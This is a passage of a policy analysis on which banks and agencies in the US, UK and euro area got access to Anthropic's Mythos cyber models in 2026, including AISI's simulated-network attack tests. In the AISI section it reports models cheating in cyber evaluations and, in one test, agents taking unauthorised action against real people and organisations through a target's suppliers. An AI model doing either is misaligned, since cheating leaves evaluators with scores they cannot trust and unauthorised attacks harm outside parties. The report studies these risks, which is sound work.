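By mid-May the model had found between several hundred and several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity, according to a source in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). The model was especially good at combining minor flaws into a serious one. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of a bank's employees and another might allow unlimited guesses at their passwords, which together could let an intruder in. Banks were now repairing some minor flaws within days that they might once have left for weeks, and they expected to take systems offline more often to do it.

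Other repairs will take far longer. Some of the flaws put pressure on banks to replace old technology whose makers were ending support. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*, Mousavizadeh of Evident, a firm that studies banks' use of AI, said big banks had privately estimated that the updates they needed would take a year. The estimate is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, an eight-week head start covers only about 15 per cent of the time needed. A bank with early access would still know where to begin, but it could not make itself safe before attackers got a similar model.

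Smaller banks mostly heard about the model's findings from larger ones. No bank could buy access unless Anthropic admitted it. This was a more basic obstacle than the two that Reuters' sources cited, the model's cost and the processing power needed to use it. Those two do not fully explain why smaller banks lacked the model, because Anthropic was offering usage credits to those it admitted, and banks do not have to run the model on their own computers, although they may have to run the copies of their own systems that it tests.

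On 27 April Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks of all sizes were concerned about access to Mythos. In the same speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she promised that regulators would keep banks informed of the risks and refine their approach to cybersecurity, but she did not offer to obtain the model for anyone.

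The large banks shared data on their findings, which helps when a small bank runs the same commercial or open-source software. A small bank also usually has less code of its own to search. Many community banks, the small local lenders, depend on outside companies for their technology, so it may matter more whether those companies can search their products with a strong model. Some community bankers told ProSight they would treat the big banks as "canaries in the coal mine". By August others were asking for regulatory standards to deal with the added risk from their suppliers, according to *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026).

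### The White House objects to 70 more organisations

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, the White House opposed the plan because of security concerns and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the additional organisations without hindering the government's own use of the model.

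The security concern had some basis, since a few outsiders had got into Mythos Preview on its first day. The concern about compute is harder to assess. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government. It gave no figures, and a company that wants to expand has an interest in making that claim. But on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, which suggests that by then it could have served another 70 organisations. Supply may have been tighter in April. If the government feared a shortage, it was in effect asking private defenders to wait so that its own agencies could use the model freely, when many of those agencies had no access.

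Neither AFP nor Axios cited a statute or order that gave the White House power to stop the expansion. The supply chain designation governed purchases by the Pentagon and its contractors, but did not restrict Anthropic's sales to other customers. The government used export controls against newer Anthropic models in June, but those controls limit supply to foreigners and would not obviously stop one American company from serving another.

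The White House still had influence over Anthropic. The company was in court over the designation, its chief executive had just met senior officials to try to repair relations, and it wanted federal agencies as customers, so it had good reason to listen to an objection it could lawfully ignore. On 2 June, about five weeks after the objection became public, Anthropic announced roughly 150 new members, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April. The objection may have delayed some organisations' access by several weeks, but it did not keep the programme small.

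### Technology chiefs without instructions

The officials who run agencies' computer systems complained that the White House had told them almost nothing about the model. Five people quoted in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* said Cairncross's office had not properly briefed the officials on how to obtain it or use it on their networks. One of the five described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic and said that many technology chiefs were "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model. Anthropic had held its own briefings for the officials in early May.

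These complaints come from anonymous sources, and another of the five partly disagreed, saying that Cairncross's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access and that some agencies wanted the model much more than others. An agency also has to confirm and fix whatever the model finds, so access is "not some magical silver bullet". Several technology chiefs had stopped waiting and were working with companies to get reports of flaws sooner and patch faster. But an agency with the model could have done all of that and also searched its own code.

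### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony on the day. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and several technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

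The order gives CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that make it easier for federal agencies, states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities, to obtain security tools. "Where appropriate", these tools are to include "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set through a classified test. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order creates no enforceable rights and depends on available funds, so a community bank cannot use it to demand access.

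A separate part sets up a voluntary arrangement in which AI developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government can help choose. The 30 days come before the release to partners, although Washington Technology described the arrangement as a review before public release. A bank chosen as a partner could receive a model a month after the government did, and still before the public.

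The order therefore gave the White House a recognised role in choosing early users, which it had lacked when it tried to help choose them in April. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and the May draft contained the same provision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A developer can therefore refuse to take part without breaking any rule in the order, though refusing may damage its relations with the government, an important customer.

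The order does not mention allied governments or foreign banks. "Trusted partners" could include them, since the text does not require partners to be American, but the order's stated purpose is to strengthen American systems. The order gives allied banks no more claim to a model than it gives community banks, and allied banks are not among the examples that CISA has to consider.

### CISA as a scanning service

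To work around the shortage of access, officials in early June were considering having CISA use Mythos to search other agencies' networks for flaws, especially in systems reachable from the internet, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*. Each agency would receive findings without needing the model, which would limit the number of users and spare smaller agencies from learning to run it. But a single team would have to understand many unfamiliar systems, and CISA had just lost a large part of its staff.

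CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, roughly nine weeks after the launch. The White House had not yet set clear terms for its use, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By early July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests the security of government systems, was scanning government code with the model. The team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Reuters could not establish how serious they were or how much code the team had covered. The work resembles the June plan, but searching some code repositories is much less than providing a regular service for the whole government.

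The executive order also led to a clearinghouse for findings and patches, called Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It is meant to check the flaws participants report, decide which patches are most urgent, and keep participants from duplicating each other's searches. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports, according to CyberScoop.

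Gold Eagle could be more useful to a small bank than the model, because a confirmed finding with a patch takes far less skill to use. But at the launch it was unclear how private companies would join or how the government would protect information about the flaws they submitted, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). A cybersecurity lawyer also warned in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that reporting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Banks may well hesitate to report theirs, since the Treasury is one of the organisers.

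### Federal access in December 2026

The public record of which federal bodies have a Mythos model is patchy, and most of it dates from the spring and summer.

| Federal body | Latest detailed public report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | June: analysts testing Mythos in classified settings | Reuters |
| CISA | July: scanning government code | Reuters |
| Commerce's AI testing centre | April: testing Mythos Preview | Axios |
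| Treasury | April: negotiating access | Axios |
| Other civilian agencies | June: some without access, others without guidance | Washington Technology |

The September court ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's models but does not require it to take Mythos away from the NSA. Civilian agencies are freer to use the models than they were in February, and the June order directs CISA to help them do so. It is not publicly known how many agencies are now using the models. CISA is still rebuilding after its staff cuts and began a year-long review of its services in October, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

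On 1 December the heads of three federal bank regulators and the Federal Reserve's Bowman appeared before a House committee, a week after the Treasury's financial crimes unit took some systems offline because of a break-in. Bowman said the Federal Reserve was working with the industry to understand how banks use AI models to find and patch flaws. All four officials told the committee they were protecting their own systems, but in Bracken's (2026) account, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, none of them said whether their agency had Mythos.

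## The United Kingdom: early testing by government, and access for British banks

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was testing Claude Mythos Preview in simulated cyberattacks, while Britain's largest banks had no access to the model. Britain is therefore a good case for checking whether a government that helps test new models gets earlier access for its country's companies.

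### Testing with the developer's consent

AISI opened in 2023 and says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. It depends on developers' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Because developers take part by choice, they can also decide which version of a model AISI sees, and when.

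AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model only four days later. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. It is unclear whether AISI's results prompted any of these measures.

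A government that learns about a model from a briefing, as CISA did with Mythos until June, depends on what the developer chooses to report. AISI could instead set its own tasks, give the same ones to models from rival developers, and see how much better a model did when it ran for longer. It could also study how a model got its score. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may not reflect a model's ability.

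Testing carries risks because a developer that gives a government a model to test relies on that government to contain it. During one routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through a target's suppliers, and changed its test security.

### The Last Ones: a 32-step attack

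AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

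Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, a type of task no model could complete before April 2025. But it failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but even one success on Cooling Tower is enough to show that a model can finish it.

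Anthropic led these tests only briefly. Before the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI found the two similarly capable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both new models then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

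### Zero Energy: a hardened network

AISI deliberately left no way into its hardest simulation, "Zero Energy", whereas the builders of The Last Ones had left one for the model to find. AISI spent five months on the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's civilian cyber agency, reviewed the security design. AISI expected the test to remain difficult for some time.

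The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate areas for corporate, management and research computers, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs automated protection on individual machines. The models' only objective was to take administrative control of the research area's Windows systems by recovering the "hash" of an administrator's password, the scrambled form in which Windows stores it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had done this without human help in every run they completed.

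GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

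| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small, weakly defended | Small, hardened |
| Planted way in | Yes | No |
| Security team responding | No | No |
| Best result first reported | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, although a model that succeeds only 80 per cent of the time would still achieve that in about one in every 15 such tests. The test conditions matter more than the sample size. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions sold to the public. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

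AISI also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models impersonate internal machines and reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The models still had no passwords, but AISI considers that they effectively started from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of what an intruder can do inside a network than of whether it can get in. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

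The models then formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The error doesn't explain this behaviour. For a bank whose defences mainly recognise known methods of attack, it is more worrying than the five-hour record. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a skilled human guide might take the models further.

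### From a simulated network to a real bank

A real bank is harder to attack than these networks in some ways and easier in others. It has a security team, and an intruder who sets off alarms may lose access within minutes, whereas AISI's simulations did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. But a bank also has cloud services, outside suppliers, and thousands of employees whom an attacker could deceive, and Zero Energy had none of these. The old, fragmented systems that S&P Global (2026) described at many banks may also contain flaws that a newly built test network lacks.

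The objective was also narrow. Recovering an administrator's password hash is a serious breach, but an attacker who wants to steal money still has to understand the payment systems, get a transfer past the bank's checks and stay hidden until it goes through. AISI has not shown that a model can do that in a live bank.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised several of these limits in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July. Bailey (2026) wrote that success in simulations did not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets, that the best models still struggled to work persistently and covertly, and that they could be expensive to use at scale. Zero Energy has since weakened the argument about cost, at least for a single attack, because almost any criminal could afford $168. It does not affect the argument about covert work, because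 nobody was looking for the intruder.

DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explained in June that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding. Tests on real systems would show more. The Bank of England has a scheme called CBEST in which authorised testers attack a financial firm's live systems, and UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that the Bank is considering AI scenarios for it. The British government has also been exploring the use of frontier models to defend its own departments.

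AISI's work told British officials how dangerous the models were, but its simulations could not find flaws in any bank's own code.

### A week that became months

On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Five days later, a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) expected the rollout to British and other European banks to take days or weeks, because Anthropic was checking that it could do this securely.

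In late May, Bailey confirmed that British banks still did not have the model, according to Value The Markets' *The Cybersecurity AI Challenge Facing UK Banks and the Role of OpenAI*. By 14 July, 89 days after White's statement, very few banks in Britain had it, and those were mainly the UK operations of American lenders, according to Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the government's "AI champion" for financial services. Reuters interviewed her for Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The week before, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks had said that big British lenders had no timeline for access.

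Rees did not name the banks that had access. At least five large American banks had been using Mythos Preview since April, so some of their London operations may have shared their parents' access. "Mainly" means that one or two British-owned banks may also have had it, but the large lenders that serve most British customers plainly did not get the access promised in April.

The US government caused at least part of the delay. The White House's objection to admitting about 70 more organisations became public only in late April, after the promised week was over. Officials may have raised it privately before then, but Anthropic's own security checks could also explain the first missed date. The objection is a likelier cause of the delay in May, though it isn't publicly known whether British banks were among the 70. Anthropic went ahead with an even larger expansion on 2 June, but the big British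 lenders were still waiting in July.

The evidence is clearer from June onwards, when the US government restricted who could use the newer Mythos 5. At the end of that month, Anthropic had permission to release it to trusted American organisations. By mid-July, Anthropic had begun a rollout abroad and told Seers that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for more partners. British banks were then waiting for both the US government and Anthropic.

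Little else is public about British banks' access to Mythos. They could use Claude Security's Mythos 5 scans from 21 August, 120 days after the end of the week White meant by "next week", and could apply to the expanded Cyber Verification Program from October. It is not publicly clear which large British banks have done either.

AISI's research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough guide to how much those months could have mattered. In July, AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well in its tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that pattern had held for Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a free equivalent at some point between August and November. A bank that started scanning in late August would then have had a head start of three months at most, and possibly none. AISI warned, however, that the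 pattern might not hold for a jump as large as the one Mythos Preview made.

Bailey wrote in July that many firms were already using the latest models they could get to find flaws and strengthen their defences. OpenAI had also offered nine British financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Value The Markets. The plain GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview in AISI's attack simulations, which suggests that those nine lost less by waiting for Mythos than the attention to it implied. But the simulations tested attacks on networks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model can search a bank's old source code.

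### The Bank of England prepares banks for more flaws

The Bank of England supervises British banks and can press them to improve their defences, but it can't require an American developer to serve them. It has worked mainly through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a group of financial firms and public authorities that plans for disruption and that the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance. CMORG met on 22 April to discuss Mythos and concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). That was a confident judgement, given that Mythos had only recently launched and most of the large British banks had never tried it.

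The authorities soon sounded less comfortable. In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, issued a joint statement on what firms should do about governance, finding and fixing flaws, suppliers, protection, and recovery. The FCA text also asked firms to consider automated and AI-based defences that could keep pace with AI-driven attacks. CMORG held a webinar that month on reducing the risks, and in June it published guidance that combined comments from industry and public authorities, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026).

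In its *Financial Stability Report* on 7 July, the Bank told firms to act on the May statement, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). Bailey explained the reasoning in a letter two days later. The Bank had considered three scenarios that differed in how quickly firms fixed flaws, how the technology developed and how soon attackers got it. In all three, banks faced many more flaws to assess and repair.

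This could threaten the financial system even if nobody attacked it. Banks and their suppliers would have to change their software faster and more often, and hundreds of firms might install the same faulty patch in the same week. Earlier access to Mythos would not remove this risk, and a bank without enough engineers to deal with the model's findings might increase it.

Bailey therefore put as much weight on recovery as on prevention. The Bank was considering whether firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or switch to a stand-in that provides minimum service. It also planned to test disruption that hits many firms at once. He accepted that some restriction on access was an important way to manage the risk, but called for more progress on international cooperation.

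In July the Bank of England also started a forum where institutions share their experience of using frontier AI for defence. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* describes the members as systemically important deposit-takers and market infrastructures, such as payment systems, in groups with headquarters in the UK. The few banks in Britain that had Mythos that month were mainly branches of American groups, so the forum left out most of the banks with first-hand experience of Mythos. The Bank publishes the forum's main themes, which can also help smaller banks.

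### Advice that needs no restricted model

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and advises every kind of organisation. It responded to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day AISI published the results. Its advice, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), was to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, and a bank can do both without Mythos.

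The attacks that the NCSC had seen by then support this advice. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the flaws they exploited was new. A bank would have stopped these attacks if it had fixed its known flaws, but might not have if it had Mythos and a long list of flaws still to repair.

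Only three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne expected worse, because AI could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Horne's colleague Dave Chismon had argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

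Patching within hours is hard to reconcile with the Bank's fear of faulty changes. The first half of the NCSC's advice helps, because patches for systems that nobody can reach from the internet can usually wait for proper testing. A bank that disconnects systems it doesn't need to expose has fewer emergency patches to install and can assign its best engineers to them.

### Did testing bring earlier access?

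Britain's early testing of Mythos did not get its large banks early access. AISI had results on the model in April, but three months later the country's biggest lenders still didn't know when they would get it. US government testing doesn't explain why the largest American banks got access sooner either, since Anthropic had picked one as a launch partner and officials had just urged the others to use the model.

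AISI had little leverage to get British banks access, because its arrangements with developers are voluntary. If it made tests conditional on access for the banks, a developer could decline to take part. Anthropic wanted to check that each bank could keep a model secure before admitting it, and AISI's tests do not show this. After June, access also needed the US government's permission, which a good working relationship between AISI and Anthropic could not replace.

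There are hints of a smaller advantage. Anthropic publicly promised British institutions access before reports emerged that other European banks would get it within days or weeks, so Britain may have had higher priority. London's importance as a financial centre would explain this just as well. OpenAI made its offer to nine British institutions soon after AISI had tested GPT-5.5, but it also had a commercial reason to court banks that were still waiting for access from Anthropic, its main rival.

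British authorities got independent evidence about the models early. By the time AISI joined the NCSC, regulators and banks at a CMORG meeting in May, it had already tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The large British banks at the meeting could not yet run Mythos on their own code, but they could hear from AISI how the models behaved.

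## The euro area: banks and supervisors without access

By 13 May 2026, some of the largest American banks had been testing Claude Mythos Preview for a month, but euro-area banks still did not have it. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, confirmed this that day in an interview, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (ECB, 2026). He probably meant banks headquartered in the euro area. The ECB also supervises European subsidiaries of American banks, and some of those may have benefited from their parents' access.

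Elderson called the situation unfortunate but said that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction". European authorities then tried to get access to the model while telling banks to prepare without it. It took until September for a single EU agency to get access.

### Asking Washington and asking Anthropic

German supervisors called on governments to ask Washington for access. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the issue on 4 May at a meeting of the Eurogroup, where they coordinate policy. The Next Web reported that by the end of the month the ministers, the ECB and several EU countries had demanded access, after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day.

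A European request needed Anthropic's agreement, because the company ran the programme. In practice, it also needed the White House not to object. The White House had just opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations, so it made sense to approach Washington.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, dealt with Anthropic directly, and the talks started badly. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission its own new model. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*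 (2026).

The EU had also made only limited progress in learning which vulnerabilities Mythos could reveal, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. These findings might have helped banks more than giving an EU agency access to the model, but Anthropic was not free to share them all because many of the flaws were in its partners' own products and others were waiting for a maintainer to write a patch.

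### An offer in June, a model in September

Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Some reports treated this offer as access, but an ENISA source told Agence Europe that nothing was confirmed yet (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides were still negotiating terms. One open question was how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

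That question justified some delay, because an agency that searches its own systems with a model on an American company's servers may reveal its weaknesses to that company. Some of the wait was therefore due to European caution, although it isn't clear how much.

The US export order of June then interrupted the process. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut off ENISA, while some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview. ENISA had never confirmed that it could use the model, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than a working tool.

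On 10 September a Commission spokesman announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The announcement came 156 days after the launch of Project Glasswing and, as Euronews noted in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but ENISA did not get it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

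### Who has access in December 2026

The Commission has confirmed access to Mythos 5 for one EU body, ENISA. ENISA also has OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, which it received before Mythos 5. Its access does not extend to banks or national agencies, which have to arrange their own.

Euro-area banks still had no access to the restricted models on 8 July, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026). Anthropic has since opened two access routes that do not depend on a bank's country.

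| Date (2026) | Euro-area banks | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | No access to Mythos | No access to Mythos |
| Early June | No access to Mythos | Offer from Anthropic, terms unsettled |
| 8 July | No access to restricted models | Waiting for Mythos |
| From 21 August | Can have Mythos 5 scan code they own, with an Enterprise plan | Waiting for Mythos |
| From 10 September | As in August | Testing Mythos 5 |
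| From October | Can also apply to use the Mythos models directly | Has Mythos 5 |

Elderson's May description of the euro area is therefore out of date. As of December, euro-area banks can apply for Mythos, though Anthropic may refuse them. Anthropic's announcements don't show how many have applied. The ESRB, the EU's systemic risk board, wrote only that the earlier, invitation-only access had reached "EU institutions" but not every member state.

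### Three gaps

In June the ESRB raised its threat level from "elevated" to "severe", according to Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector*. In a July note setting out its reasons, the ESRB argued that frontier models widen the gaps between countries, between attackers and defenders, and between well-resourced and poorly resourced institutions.

The gap between countries is the best documented. Developers first gave access mainly to American institutions. The ESRB counted only one prominent developer headquartered in the EU, Mistral in France, and said the other leading developers were in the United States and China. Its account of events in June was less reliable, because it described Project Glasswing as "effectively halted" while Cisco and Dragos were still using the preview model.

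The ESRB expected attackers to have a "decisive" advantage over defenders in the short to medium term. It pointed to banks' need to test patches, their dependence on suppliers that may be slow to adopt the models, and their use of old systems that weren't designed with security in mind. These constraints are real, but they don't show how large the advantage is. The ESRB conceded that data on real-world use were limited, and the main measurements it cited came from AISI's The Last Ones, which had no defenders.

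Small institutions are at a disadvantage because many security costs are fixed. A bank with 200 employees needs specialists, licences for defensive tools and someone to deal with regulators, and these cost it far more per customer than they cost a large bank. The ESRB suggested extending existing industry schemes so that institutions could use frontier models together. Giving every bank its own access would not close the gap between small and large banks and might widen it, since a large bank can fix many more of the vulnerabilities a model finds.

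The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) went further than the note and called for measures to secure "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and its member states. It also warned that access for only some countries or types of institution would fragment the single market. This concern about competition is reasonable, but it conflicts with the quickest way to protect the financial system, which is to give access first to the few banks and payment systems whose failure would do the most damage. The ESRB did not specify who should obtain access or how, and its warnings are not binding.

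### One flaw in many banks

Banks buy much of their technology from the same suppliers and build on the same open-source components. An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can write one exploit and use it against every bank that has not installed the patch. Someone who breaks into a supplier may reach all its customers at once.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why this worries a body that watches the whole system. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 per cent chance of an outage on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, three or more banks will fail together on about one day in 9,000. If every outage comes from a flaw that all ten share, they will all fail together on one day in 100. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, but a joint failure of three or more is about 90 times more likely in the second. Real banks fall between these extremes.

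The ECB found that outside suppliers were involved in about 20 per cent of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). EU law requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, and supervisors can use these to trace some of the links between firms and suppliers. But the ESRB pointed out that some firms are exempt and that the registers may miss a supplier's own suppliers, including open-source components. Supervisors may therefore not know in advance which banks a flaw will affect.

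This is the ESRB's strongest argument that the danger is systemic, but it does little to justify giving each bank a restricted model, because the software's maker has to patch a shared flaw. European companies that write banking software have a better case for access. American members of Glasswing had little reason to search a product used mainly in Europe, and its maker could not search it with Mythos until Anthropic admitted the company or opened its scanning service. Payment and settlement systems also have a strong case because, as the ESRB noted, banks can't easily replace them.

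### Access as leverage

The ESRB feared that a foreign government could use access to frontier models as a "coercion tool" against the EU. It compared limits on models to existing restrictions on advanced chips and rare earth minerals. It thought other countries might permanently classify the models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Banks elsewhere would then have an advantage over European ones, and investors who doubted Europe's defences might demand higher returns for lending to its banks.

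The June export order showed that Washington could interrupt access, but the ESRB gave no example of the US government demanding a concession in return for a model. Its fear of such demands is plausible, especially where a bank has built its defences around one American supplier, but it is still a supposition.

In a press release on 7 July, the ESRB called on the EU to build its own capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy". That might eventually reduce the danger, but it could not help a bank facing Mythos-class attackers in 2026.

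### Three invented crises

The ESRB added three hypothetical scenarios to its note without assigning them probabilities. In the mildest, criminals use limited models bought on illicit markets to rob small banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Banks mostly suffer minor losses, but one fails. Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage, and worried customers move their money from small banks to large ones.

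In another scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models for themselves and spy on European finance. Within three months they have hidden access to most large banks and financial authorities. The ECB notices more sophisticated attacks but believes nobody has broken in. Payments continue as normal while foreign competitors learn European banks' plans.

In the worst scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and secretly prepares attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems. When it fears that the model is about to leak, it attacks early, spreads false information to frighten the public and gives the model to criminals. The financial system suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

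In all three scenarios from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), European institutions lack comparable AI models. In the espionage scenario, the ESRB states that this "severely impairs" their ability to detect and remove intruders. But the ESRB assumed this result when it wrote the scenario, so the scenario is not evidence that access would have prevented the damage. A useful comparison would run the same crisis with and without access, and vary how fast banks patch and recover. The scenarios are more useful for drills, in which a bank can ask how it would notice an intruder who never disrupts anything, or how it would pay salaries if the settlement system were down for a week.

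### The ECB asks for plans

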